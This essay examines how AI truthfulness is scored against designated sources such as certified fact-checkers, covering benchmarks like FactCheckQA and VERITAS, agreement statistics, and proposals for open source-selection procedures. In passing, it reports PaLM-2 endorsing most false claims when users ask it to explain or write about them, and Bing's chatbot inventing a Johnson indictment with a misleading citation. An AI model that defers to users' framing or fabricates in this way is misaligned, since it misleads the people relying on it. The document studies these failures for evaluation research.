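# Who chooses the reference facts when AI truthfulness is measured by agreement with chosen sources

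## What it means to measure truthfulness against chosen sources

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to write replies to questions and instructions. People often ask these programs factual questions, so developers and outside researchers want to know how often the replies are true. A common method is to pick a set of sources, treat what they state as correct, and count how often the model's replies agree with them. Anyone can repeat the count, but what it means depends on who picked the sources and why.

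For many questions, the choice of sources hardly matters. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google Research, contrasts "What's the capital of Germany?" with "Did COVID-19 leak from a lab?" Any atlas can answer the first question, but the second has no comparable standard reference, and the sources that might be chosen contradict one another.

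Suppose a model is asked whether the virus that causes Covid-19 leaked from a lab, and it answers "Yes." An evaluator who uses the White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025), subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19", as the reference would score the answer as correct, but one who uses the World Health Organization would not. WHO's advisory group of 27 experts concluded that the weight of available evidence suggests the virus passed to people from animals (WHO, 2025). The organisation's director-general still kept every hypothesis open, including a lab leak, and WHO reported that China had not shared early genetic sequences or details of the work done in Wuhan's laboratories. *Trump Administration Incorrectly Claims Certainty About Origin of Coronavirus* (2025), published by FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, objected to the US administration's certainty. By that standard,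 a flat "yes" fails because it claims certainty, and a flat "no" presumably would too.

The evaluator cannot settle the disagreement by working out the answer. Many scientists favour an animal origin for COVID-19 but have also said that it may never be proved, according to CTV News' *White House touts COVID-19 lab leak theory on new website*. Carlson (2026), in *Animal spillover?*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the release of pandemic diaries by Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious-disease institute, had revived the argument. The evaluator therefore defers to somebody else, as most people do when a question is beyond their competence.

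### Truthfulness, fidelity and designated sources

*Truthfulness* is how closely a model's statements match reality, regardless of any source. *Fidelity* is how closely they match the *designated sources*, meaning the publishers, documents or databases an evaluator has chosen as the standard. The *certifier* is the person or body that decides which sources count.

Research papers usually call fidelity "faithfulness", and they use both that word and "truthfulness" loosely. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) defines faithfulness as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", though these are different things. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), "truthfulness" covers agreement with either world knowledge or a given text, even a fictional one. Readers therefore have to look up what the researchers compared the answers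 with to interpret a truthfulness score.

Bashlovkina and colleagues use a bogus recipe for a cow-egg omelette to separate fidelity to a source from truth. If a model is asked to summarise the recipe and conveys all the steps, it has succeeded at the task with perfect fidelity, even though cows do not lay eggs. Real tests work the same way. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), language models turned structured records into sentences, and other models scored each text from 1 to 5 for agreement with the records, deducting marks for omissions and unsupported additions. An error in a record does not lower the score if the model copies it accurately.

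The Google team's method depends on treating truthfulness as a special case of fidelity. Fidelity is agreement with a given set of documents, which can be anything, such as a conversation, some Wikipedia passages or a table of statistics. If the set were all true knowledge about the world, agreeing with the documents would be the same as agreeing with reality. In symbols, if F(C) is the share of a model's statements that agree with a corpus C, and W is the corpus that holds every truth and no falsehood, then truthfulness is F(W).

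Nobody has W, and anyone who could compile it would already know which statements are true and would not need a corpus. The evaluator therefore computes F(C) for some real C and hopes that the result is close to F(W). Where C contains a mistake, a model scores higher for repeating it than for correcting it. Where C does not cover a claim, the evaluator must either drop the claim or treat its absence as a judgement. Bashlovkina and colleagues acknowledge that even trusted publishers get things wrong. They call a model's agreement with such publishers on disputed or uncertain claims *trusted source alignment*, and their diagram shows it as a region partly outside truthfulness for this reason.

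An international standard quoted in the US government's AI risk framework defines accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". It doesn't specify who decides which values to accept. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who cites the definition in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also recalls an old split in philosophy between correspondence theories, on which a statement is true if it matches reality, and coherence theories, on which it is true if it fits a larger system of beliefs. A fidelity score is in effect a test of coherence, which evaluators use in the hope of learning whether statements match reality. Jones and Bergen (2024) concede in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of work on persuasion and deception by language models, that their notion of what is true is always provisional and likely to carry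 the biases of the research community.

Researchers regularly use several stand-ins for the ideal corpus. Wikipedia is free and broad, and researchers sometimes supplement it. *Beyond Questions* (2026), for example, uses each subject's Wikipedia article plus up to 20 web documents as the reference. It estimates that 20 web documents hold 55% of the information found in 50 documents and 41% of that found in 200, so a true statement can easily fall outside the reference. Knowledge bases store facts as structured records, such as a country paired with its capital, which a program can look up without processing prose. In fact-checks, journalists investigate one claim and publish a *verdict* on it. The Google team built its test set, FactCheckQA, from these articles.

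### The four choices

Measuring a model's truthfulness against any chosen sources requires someone to decide first who certifies the sources, which claims to include, how to turn verdicts into labels, and how to grade the model's answers.

The certifier may be the evaluator, who writes a list of sources, or an outside body. The Google team relied on the International Fact-Checking Network, accepting publishers that had signed its code of principles. The network assesses its signatories every year. In the lab-leak example, the choice of certifier alone determines whether the same reply is scored as right or wrong.

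Before including a claim, an evaluator has to decide that it has a checkable answer and specify the place and date it applies to. Bashlovkina and colleagues give the example "Both female Prime Ministers have been Conservatives", which was true in the United Kingdom in 2019, false there in 2023, and false in New Zealand at any time. An evaluator who works from fact-checks also inherits the fact-checkers' choice of which claims to investigate. Even if every verdict is sound, the collection can give a lopsided picture if the fact-checkers mostly checked claims of one kind.

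Fact-checkers write their verdicts in prose, so evaluators have to use judgement to turn them into labels. One British fact-check in the Google data concerns the claim that 19.2 million people in the UK declined a first Covid-19 vaccine. The checker rated it an overestimate because the figure includes many children who had not been offered the vaccine. An evaluator could label the claim false, create a middle category or exclude it. Excluding such claims makes scoring simpler but removes the ones that are hardest to judge.

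The way answers are graded can affect a truthfulness score more than anything else. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, took 900 answers that three small models had given to questions with short reference answers. A human annotator labelled each answer as factually correct or not, and could consult outside sources where the reference was not enough to decide. Seven language models then judged the same answers under different instructions. Under a strict instruction, a judge was to flag any answer with content that the reference does not support. Under a looser one, it was to flag only answers that contradict the reference or contain a false specific claim. If the question is who wrote a certain novel and the reference is only a name, an answer that gives the right name and adds the correct year of publication fails the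 strict rule and passes the looser one.

The difference was large for some judges. Against the human labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 of the 900 answers under the strict instruction and 76 under the looser one, but the errors it missed rose from 4 to 47. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, from 84 wrong flags to 54, so the two judges evidently applied the strict instruction differently. When the researchers cut the extra material out of answers and ran the strict instruction again, the rate of wrong flags fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which suggests that correct additions caused many of them. Nobody consulted W even here. Valjakka and colleagues define "true" as correct under their annotation procedure, and one person supplied the main set of labels.

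### Measuring agreement

Evaluators need a measure of agreement, whether between two fact-checkers or between a model and its sources. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items that both label the same way. It can be misleading, because two raters who label nearly everything "false" will nearly always agree, even if neither has read the claims.

*Chance-corrected agreement* is meant to deal with this. The usual version for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

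κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their own overall rates of "true" and "false". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. In this invented example, two fact-checkers rate the same 100 claims.

| | B rates "true" | B rates "false" | Total |
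|---|---|---|---|
| **A rates "true"** | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **A rates "false"** | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| **Total** | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The checkers agree on 2 + 88 = 90 claims, so Po is 0.90. By chance they would both choose "true" with probability 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049 and both choose "false" with probability 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649, so Pe is about 0.87. Kappa is then 0.0302 / 0.1302, or about 0.23. Random labelling at these rates would produce 87% agreement, and the checkers did only slightly better. They agreed on two of the 12 claims that at least one of them called true.

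In such tables, kappa depends heavily on how the items are split between the categories. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared cases in which the raters agree on 90 of 100 items. If all 90 fall in one category, kappa is −0.05; if 85 fall in one and 5 in the other, it is 0.44. An even split of 45 and 45 would give 0.80. The effect also occurs in real data. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three raters classify 57 clinical trials by whether each had randomised individuals or communities. Nearly all had randomised individuals, and the raters reached 84% agreement with a kappa of 0.04. Fact-checks are skewed too, with false verdicts outnumbering true ones by about seven to one in the Google collection.

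Statisticians disagree about the remedy. Zec and colleagues would replace kappa with AC1, which came to 0.88 on their trials, while Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic. There is a good case for keeping kappa for fact-checks, because a low value is a fair warning that the checkers do not agree about the rare category, though it does not show that they contradict each other often. Readers also cannot safely rank studies by kappa. *An information-oriented paradigm in evaluating accuracy and agreement in radiology* includes one pair of readers who agree on 73.4% of diagnoses and another who agree on 99.4%, and both pairs have a kappa of 0.5. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, suggest reporting two or more measures, and printing the full table would also help.

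Kappa is easier to interpret when the categories are closer to balanced, as in the study by Valjakka and colleagues, where 38% to 51% of each model's answers were wrong according to the human labels. Two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.81 on the 300 answers they both labelled. GPT-5.4's kappa with the main annotator was 0.02 to 0.31 under the strict instruction and 0.62 to 0.78 under the looser one, depending on which model had written the answers.

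Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead: α = 1 − Do / De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 0.24 for the invented table, so lopsided categories lower it too. According to *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, alpha works for any number of raters and any kind of scale, and it allows missing ratings as long as at least two raters have assessed each item. This is useful for fact-checking, where ratings are usually missing because fact-checkers choose their own claims.

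Correlation suits numerical scores, such as the 0-to-100 scores from *credibility raters* (organisations that score whole news outlets or websites for reliability). It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, which is weaker than agreement. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* gives the example of a heart-rate method that always reads 10 beats too high. Its readings have a correlation of 1 with those of an accurate method but never match them. Similarly, if one credibility rater always gives 20 points fewer than another and the pass mark is 60, an outlet with scores of 75 and 55 is a designated source on only one rater's list.

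There are three main positions on which list of sources, if any, should be the standard. The first is that evaluators should use certified fact-checkers, because they publish their evidence and an outside body inspects their methods. The second is that evaluators should choose sources through an open procedure, with written rules and records that anyone can examine and challenge. The third is that evaluators should judge each claim on the evidence for it, without a list of approved sources.

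## The case for certified fact-checkers as the standard

Bashlovkina and colleagues argue that pursuing absolute truth may be impractical or even impossible for controversial or uncertain claims. Language models answer questions about such claims anyway. They learn from huge collections of web text in which good and bad sources contradict one another, so a model can easily repeat a bad source and mislead the people who rely on it. An evaluator who doesn't know the truth can still check whether a model's answers tend to match those of certified fact-checkers.

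TruthfulQA, a 2021 test built around common misconceptions, uses statements written by its researchers and labeled by non-experts. The Google team objects that common sense can settle any controversy over such statements, so they reveal little about harder cases. Fact-checkers look for harder cases: PolitiFact, a prominent American fact-checker, picks verifiable statements that would make a typical person wonder whether they are true. Anyone who doubts a label can read the article behind it.

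Another argument for using certified fact-checkers is that an outside body chooses the publishers. Google was testing its own models, so if its researchers had picked the publishers themselves, a sceptic could have suspected them of favouring those their models agreed with. They instead used signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which is part of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism non-profit. The network's list existed before the test and served other purposes, so Google could hardly have rigged it.

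### From fact-check to test question

The team's test set, FactCheckQA, relies on ClaimReview, a set of tags that many fact-checkers add to their articles so that programs can find the claim, the verdict and the date. The team added each publisher's country. In one entry, dated 12 January 2023, the Indian site NewsMeter rates the claim "Scribbling on bank notes make them invalid" as "False".

Many claims make no sense outside their article. An earlier collection includes the claim that a video shows a jet of water flipping a child at a park, which a model cannot assess without the video. The Google team wrote simple rules to remove claims about pictures and videos, along with questions, unattributed quotations, whole paragraphs and sentences with an unexplained "he" or "this". The team then used FLAN-UL2, a publicly available language model, to check whether each remaining claim was a full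 sentence in the indicative mood. This left 20,871 claims, all in English and mostly from 2020 to 2023.

The team also wrote rules to convert the verdicts into labels. A claim counted as false if its verdict contained "false" or "scam", and as true if it contained "correct" other than in "not correct". The rules produced 1,710 true claims (8%), 12,515 false ones (60%) and 6,646 others (32%), which include satire, outdated truths, mixtures of true and false, and misleading statements that are not lies. Anyone can rerun such rules, but they are crude. Taken literally, the first would label a "partly false" claim as false.

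The main test uses only the 14,225 claims labelled true or false. For each claim, a program writes a prompt containing the date of the fact-check, the country, the question "Is it true that" followed by the claim, and an instruction to answer with one word, yes or no. The date matters because a claim can stop being true or stop being controversial. Supposed cures for Covid-19, for example, were controversial in 2020 but much less so a few years later. The program discards any reply it cannot read as yes or no.

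The score does not depend on how the model reached its answer, so a model that memorised the fact-checkers' verdict does as well as one that reasoned its way to it.

### Balanced accuracy and the PaLM-2 results

Since 88% of the 14,225 claims are false, a program that answered "no" every time would be right 88% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* closes this loophole by averaging two success rates:

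balanced accuracy = (share of true claims answered "yes" + share of false claims answered "no") / 2

The program that always answers "no" scores (0 + 1) / 2, or 50%, the same as a coin toss. Google's researchers tested three sizes of PaLM-2, the company's 2023 language model. The plain accuracy figures for the models in this table can be calculated from the success rates and the number of claims of each kind.

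| | True claims right | False claims right | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0% | 100% | 88% | 50% |
| PaLM-2 XXS | 5% | 96% | 85% | 51% |
| PaLM-2 S | 67% | 77% | 76% | 72% |
| PaLM-2 L | 83% | 77% | 78% | 80% |

The smallest model scores higher than the other two on plain accuracy, and the program that always answers "no" scores higher than all three. Balanced accuracy ranks the models in order of size. These models are long out of date, but the choice of measure still matters. Balanced accuracy also has a drawback. The 1,710 true claims carry half the weight, so one mislabelled true claim can move the score about as much as seven mislabelled false ones. The labels for true claims come from rules that search for words like "correct".

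The team ran its other experiments on PaLM-2 S. Leaving out the date and country lowered balanced accuracy from 72% to 71%. Adding the titles and snippets of ten Google search results, all published before the fact-check, raised it to 74%, and the whole gain came from false claims. The researchers had expected more from search and suggested that their method was too simple or that relevant pages had since disappeared from the web. Comparing the model's internal probabilities for "yes" and "no", instead of reading its written answer, improved accuracy more than search did, to 77% on the same claims.

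The wording of the prompt made a much bigger difference. Under the neutral wording, the model agreed with 67% of true claims. When the user said they had seen the claim that day and asked whether it was likely to be true, agreement fell to 56%. When the user asked the model to explain why the claim was true, or to write a short article about it, the model agreed with 97% or 98% of true claims, but also with more than 80% of false ones.

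Missing knowledge cannot fully explain this result. As a control, the researchers used 190 countries whose capitals the model named correctly when asked directly. When asked to explain why some other city was the capital, the model answered as if the claim were true about 71% of the time. For example, it explained why Munich is the capital of Germany. The model graded its own open-ended replies, and human checks found that its grading was 85% accurate. The 72% score therefore applies to neutral questions and is a poor guide to what the model writes for someone who already believes the claim.

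The 6,646 claims with mixed verdicts needed a different procedure, because neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer to a half-truth. The model gave free-form answers, and PaLM-2 S judged whether each answer agreed with the fact-check it was given. The agreement rate was 58% when a neutral question invited step-by-step reasoning, 40% when the prompt asked the model to explain the claim, and 36% when it asked for an article.

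The 58% is not comparable with the 72%, because balanced accuracy needs exactly two labels and the team had to use plain accuracy here. The 58% also depends on how well the judge performed. Nobody has established what chance would be for free-form answers, so the figure can't be read as slightly better than chance. As a result, nearly a third of the collection has no score that is easy to interpret.

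### Tests of newer models

Researchers have since applied the same idea to newer models, using new claims and different labelling rules. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) assembled 61,514 claims in 30 languages. For claims made after 2020, they kept only publishers that were recognised by the IFCN or on the Duke Reporters' Lab's worldwide list. They sorted verdicts into five categories rather than setting aside the ones that were hard to classify, so "half true" became "partly false/misleading".

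OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest accuracy in that study, at 73%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. The 73% can only refer to the claims it classified, so it matched the fact-checkers on roughly four in ten claims overall. The Google protocol also leaves out replies without a clear answer. This did little harm with PaLM-2, because such replies never exceeded 2%, but under such a rule a model that often declines to answer could score well by answering only the easy questions.

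DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, compared 15 models' verdicts with PolitiFact's on more than 6,000 claims, using the full six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They measured agreement with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common labels equally. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 unaided. Web search brought only moderate gains, even though the fact-checks were on the web.

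The researchers then supplied summaries of the PolitiFact articles that best matched each claim. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best result rose to 0.90, from 0.27 without the summaries. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that picked out the right summary only had to copy the answer. The 0.90 therefore measures almost entirely how faithfully the model repeated PolitiFact's verdicts. A developer can evidently get a model to agree with a designated source by supplying that source, whether or not the model is good at checking claims.

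*VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the Google test that uses models from 2026. It contains 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations in 54 languages, with more planned every quarter until at least the end of 2028. It includes pictures and videos, which the Google team filtered out. This is a substantial improvement, because by one estimate it cites, visual misinformation accounts for up to 80% of fact-checked claims. It accepts only publishers certified by either the IFCN or the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), a condition that removed about 16% of the fact-checks collected.

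Four language models read each fact-check and rate the claim from −1 (false or misleading as presented) to +1 (acceptable). When people rated 204 of the claims, they chose the same one of three broad categories 97.5% of the time. The models under test then rate the claims without seeing the fact-check, and their score is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the two ratings. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always answered "not enough information" would get about 1. The researchers regard 0.1 as a reasonable threshold for acceptable fact-checking. The results below are for claims from the first quarter of 2026 and include the share of answers in the right broad category.

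| | Error without search | Error with search | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 62% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 81% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 42% | 77% |

Search helped Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 far more than it had helped PaLM-2. The ranking again depends on the measure. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right category much more often than Claude Opus 4.6 but had the larger error, because squaring the gaps penalises confident mistakes heavily. Nearly all its mistakes were on acceptable claims, where its error was 1.210, compared with 0.049 on faulty ones. Always answering "don't know" would have produced a smaller error on the acceptable claims. The smallest PaLM-2 also tended to answer "no".

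Rothermel and colleagues also found that, without search, the average error rose from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8 for claims made after a model's training data ended. They take this as strong evidence that models partly remember older claims and their published verdicts. The newest entry in FactCheckQA dates from June 2023, so a high score on it today would partly reflect memory. The Google team's definition allows this because it counts agreement however the model reaches it. People who want to know how a model will handle new rumours need to test it on claims made after its training data ended.

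True claims are still scarce. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) started with data in which 90% of the claims were false, then balanced the true and false claims, which left a much smaller set. In the VERITAS data, only about 0.3% of fact-checks yielded an acceptable claim. The VERITAS team had language models rewrite faulty claims into correct ones, and these rewrites now make up about half of the collection. Tests on two models found no strong evidence that the rewrites can be recognized by their style. But no fact-checker issued a verdict on them, so half the labels depend on a language model's reading of an article about a different claim.

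### What the certifier checks

How much these labels should be trusted depends partly on what certification involves. The IFCN launched its code in September 2016. Facebook made signing the code a minimum condition for fact-checkers who wanted to work with it, according to IFCN's *International Fact-Checking Network fact-checkers' code of principles* (2016). Outside assessors have reviewed applicants since January 2017, according to IFCN's transparency report for 2020.

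IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* sets 31 criteria under five principles, which cover non-partisanship, sources, funding, methods and corrections. No state, party or politician may control a signatory's editorial work. Signatories must apply the same standard of evidence to every claim, whoever made it, and identify their sources so that readers can repeat the work. They should check the key elements of a claim against more than one source, unless only one is relevant, and present the evidence on both sides. An independent organisation must disclose every source that provides 5% or more of its revenue. When someone offers credible evidence of a mistake that merits correction, the signatory must correct it openly.

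All of this concerns policy and process. An assessor presumably has to read some fact-checks to see whether an applicant complies, but no criterion requires the assessor to establish that the verdicts are right. A fact-checker can follow every rule and still reach a wrong verdict, and two signatories can follow the same rules and disagree. Still, careful methods seem to make mistakes rarer, and published evidence seems to make them easier to find. That is a good reason to prefer a signatory to an unknown website, but a much weaker reason to treat 14,225 individual verdicts as correct.

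According to an earlier version of the IFCN's application page, applicants paid $200, and the network paid an expert from the region $350 for an assessment, which its advisory board then had to confirm with at least six votes. Several board members worked for fact-checkers, including Africa Check in South Africa and Chequeado in Argentina, and they recused themselves from votes on their own organisations. If the assessor recommended rejection, applicants could appeal, or revise their application and resubmit it as often as they liked. The profession therefore largely certifies itself, with outside help. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers* (Gehrke and Heinrich, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 assessors and board members from the IFCN and its European counterpart, reports that little research exists on how the assessments work in practice.

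The yearly assessment that Google's researchers cited no longer applies to every signatory. *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds* explains that those with five successful renewals now go through it every two years. It also reports 182 signatories in 57 countries. The list changes over time, and a notice on IFCN's *Signatories* page explains that some organisations with expired status may be awaiting renewal, so an evaluator who uses the list should record the date and keep a copy.

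Bashlovkina and colleagues concede that trusted publishers make mistakes, and they write that the sources should ideally come from a consensus of publishers, not from certification by one organisation. They do not explain how to establish such a consensus. In the meantime, *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) offers a sensible way to describe the results. It compares models' treatment of news outlets with one credibility rater's scores, and presents agreement as alignment with one professional standard, not as ground truth about any outlet. A FactCheckQA score could also be described this way.

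Accepting a second certifier, as VERITAS does, reduces dependence on one organisation. The EFCSN has two assessors evaluate each applicant blind and reviews its members every two years, according to Full Fact's *International networks*. Full Fact, a British fact-checker, belongs to both networks, so the two lists overlap. An evaluator could score the same models against each list to see whether their ranking changes.

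Adding certifiers, however, means deciding which ones to accept. In November 2024, the Global Fact-checking Network (GFCN) published its own *Code of Responsible Fact-checking* in Moscow. Any blogger, organisation or member of the public who shares the network's principles can sign it. The IFCN's assessments are a good reason to prefer its list, but that preference is the evaluator's own judgement about certifiers, which the evaluator should state and defend.

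The approach also needs a steady supply of fact-checks, which is shrinking. According to PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* (2026), the Duke Reporters' Lab counted 30 fact-checking outlets that stopped publishing in 2025 and only 10 that opened. In the survey for IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 76% of organisations described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. The share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75% in 2024 to 56% in 2025. A test set drawn from recent fact-checks may therefore contain fewer climate claims, even if people dispute them as much as before.

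Fact-checkers also receive money from Meta, whose models they help to grade. Meta's fact-checking programme provided an average of 34% of the surveyed organisations' revenue in 2025, down from 46% the year before. Saju, DeVerna and Rothermel and their colleagues all scored Meta's Llama models against fact-checkers' verdicts. The IFCN's code requires signatories to ensure that funders have no influence over their conclusions, and nothing in these studies suggests that Meta has had any. An evaluator who uses the verdicts to compare Meta's models with its competitors' should still disclose the funding.

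## The case for choosing sources through an open procedure

Bashlovkina and colleagues would have preferred a consensus of publishers to one organisation's certificate, but they did not explain how to reach that consensus. Supporters of open procedures try to provide a method. They argue that no list of sources is authoritative just because Google, a fact-checkers' network or a government wrote it. In their view, a list should be the standard only if outsiders can take part in choosing the sources, see the reasons for each decision and challenge the result.

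The case for an open procedure rests more on legitimacy than on accuracy. Someone who dislikes a list of sources might still accept it after a fair chance to argue against it, just as people who lose an election usually accept the result if they trust the count. A fair procedure can still produce a wrong list, so its supporters also have to show that it finds and fixes mistakes.

### A legal duty to avoid careless speech

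Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue that the law should make providers of language models align them with truth "through open, democratic processes". They want to reduce what they call careless speech, which lacks appropriate care for truth. A model's answer is careless if it responds to a factual question, sounds authoritative and has at least one of several faults. These include invented facts and references that do not support the text. An answer in which every sentence is true can still be careless if it leaves out vital context, gives no sign of uncertainty, cites nothing, or relies on one school of thought where several are well established.

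In one example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was asked why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. He never had been, but the chatbot confused him with Donald Trump, invented a scandal, and linked to a *Financial Times* article about both men's troubles. An evaluator who checked only whether the chatbot had cited a reputable newspaper would have passed the answer.

Wachter and colleagues worry less about such blatant inventions than about small errors that only an expert would notice. They also expect models to repeat the most common view in their training data, causing minority accounts of history and science to gradually fade. These harms are spread thinly over many people and years, and existing law rarely covers them. Their 2024 survey of European Union law found few duties to tell the truth, and these mostly apply only to particular sectors, professions or state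 bodies. The most promising precedent they found is a 2013 German ruling against Google, whose search box had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after a businessman's name, but the court required Google to act only once it knew about a violation.

The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose would go further, requiring providers to draw on diverse and representative sources and to report to public institutions and civil society on how they align their models. On especially contentious topics, providers would also have to consult local stakeholders. The public would take part in the retraining that follows, so that companies would not oversee it alone. OpenAI's "Democratic inputs to AI" grants paid teams to design ways for stakeholders to govern models. Wachter and colleagues call the grants a step in the right direction but insist that such schemes be open to the public.

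The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people test claims properly when they debate as equals, without coercion or deception, and anyone can object. A duty based on this idea would regulate how people investigate and justify claims, without naming one body of knowledge that models must match.

This explains whom to consult much more clearly than how to decide. If a provider consulted people about the origin of Covid-19, supporters of the White House page and scientists who favour an animal origin would presumably both count as stakeholders. A representative set of sources would include both sides, but an evaluator would still need a rule for scoring claims on which the sources disagree, and Wachter and colleagues do not supply one. Counting each side's supporters would conflict with their own objection that models turn truth into a matter of frequency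 and majority opinion.

### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Unlike many laws against lying, this standard does not require proof of intent or harm.

Evaluators would first judge how likely a statement is to be false, using all the evidence, including any that emerged later. They would then judge whether an AI system could have recognised the problem at the time. Suppose a system that sells hats tells customers that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The statement was negligent if nearly all comparable systems would have given a more accurate answer or admitted ignorance.

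This comparison fails if every hat-seller's system produces the same falsehood. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluators could train benchmark systems to score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. A statement would count as negligent if both the evaluators' score and the benchmark's score fell below a set threshold.

To rate a whole system, evaluators could average a penalty over many statements, for example (1 − accuracy)^a. With a = 1, two half-truths scored at 0.5 add up to the same penalty as one falsehood scored at 0. With a = 3, each half-truth adds only 0.125, so it takes eight to equal one falsehood. Somebody has to choose a, and the choice could change which of two models looks more truthful.

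On disputed claims, the evaluators would largely judge whether the system was overconfident. They could compare a weather forecast for a date next year with the usual weather in that place, but they have no similar comparison for the effect of minimum wages on unemployment, where informed people confidently disagree without making obvious errors. Evans and colleagues would penalise an unqualified statement that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but would allow the system to say that it does not seem to reduce employment much in most places, if the system added that many people read the evidence differently. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

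Under this rule, a flat "yes" or "no" to the lab-leak question would presumably fail, and a hedged answer leaning either way could pass. Evaluators would not have to choose between WHO and the White House, which is a real advantage. The main FactCheckQA test cannot work this way because it requires a one-word answer. Even under this rule, a skilled system could still mislead people with an answer that includes a caveat. Evans and colleagues suggest that a system might have to state the consensus position whenever it departs from it, but somebody must then decide what the consensus is.

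They propose that one body test a system before release and that an adjudicator rule on statements people report afterwards. Each would make up for a weakness in the other, since test conversations may not resemble real ones, while an adjudicator can act only after a system is in use. The evaluators should hear evidence from the developer, publish detailed reasons in at least some cases, and treat many judgements as provisional. If a penalised claim later turned out to be true, the evaluators could reverse the penalty. Cheap automated checks could handle most statements, leaving more money for expert panels or juries of randomly chosen people to judge the hardest ones.

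Evans and colleagues also warn that political interests could capture these bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda. For instance, politicians might appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings would serve as precedents. If later judges also relied on AI systems that the captured body had approved, its errors could last a long time. Beliefs could become entrenched in the same way even if no one had bad intentions.

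Their remedies include grounding judgements in evidence instead of precedent, and letting a system express a view that the adjudicator would probably reject, as long as the system discloses this. They would regard a ban on expressing an opinion, even with careful caveats, as a warning sign. They also suggest having several evaluation bodies, but concede that this makes it more likely that someone captures at least one.

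Whether extra bodies help depends on how their judgements are combined. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three bodies has an independent 10% chance of being captured. The chance that at least one is captured is 27%, but the chance that at least two are is under 3%. Majority voting would then be safer than relying on a single body, while giving each body a veto would be riskier. In practice the risks are unlikely to be independent, because a government that can capture one body can probably capture the others.

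### How Wikipedia editors judge a source

For years, Wikipedia's volunteer editors have judged sources through an open procedure. An editor who doubts a source can raise it on the reliable sources noticeboard, a public forum where others debate how well it meets the site's guideline. For bigger decisions, they hold a more formal discussion called a "request for comment", after which an editor usually assesses whether there is a consensus. The site archives the debates, so anyone can read how editors reached a judgement.

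Editors can then add the source to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, a summary table. According to the list's instructions, they generally expect at least two significant discussions first, or one uninterrupted request for comment. A discussion can count as significant with as few as two qualifying participants. Each entry links to the discussions and gives a rating, such as "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" or "deprecated". If people persistently spam links to a site, it goes on a blacklist.

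Wikipedia editors generally prohibit sources they label "deprecated" but still allow some uses. Under the perennial sources list, they can cite Occupy Democrats, a left-wing American site, for its own opinions but not for facts. Other ratings depend on the topic or the date. In 2024, after a two-month discussion among 120 editors, Wikipedia rated the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, as generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but generally reliable on other topics. More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision. The technology site CNET has a good rating for articles published before October 2020 and a bad one for those from November 2022 onwards, after it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. An evaluator who reduced these entries to a list of approved and rejected outlets would lose most of this detail.

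Wikipedia editors correct mistakes in their source ratings. In 2019 they deprecated a group of outlets associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, including the broadcaster 112 Ukraine. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, somebody pointed out in 2020 that the first discussion had not explicitly considered 112 Ukraine. Editors reconsidered it and chose the milder rating of "generally unreliable". They could find this mistake because the first discussion was on the public record.

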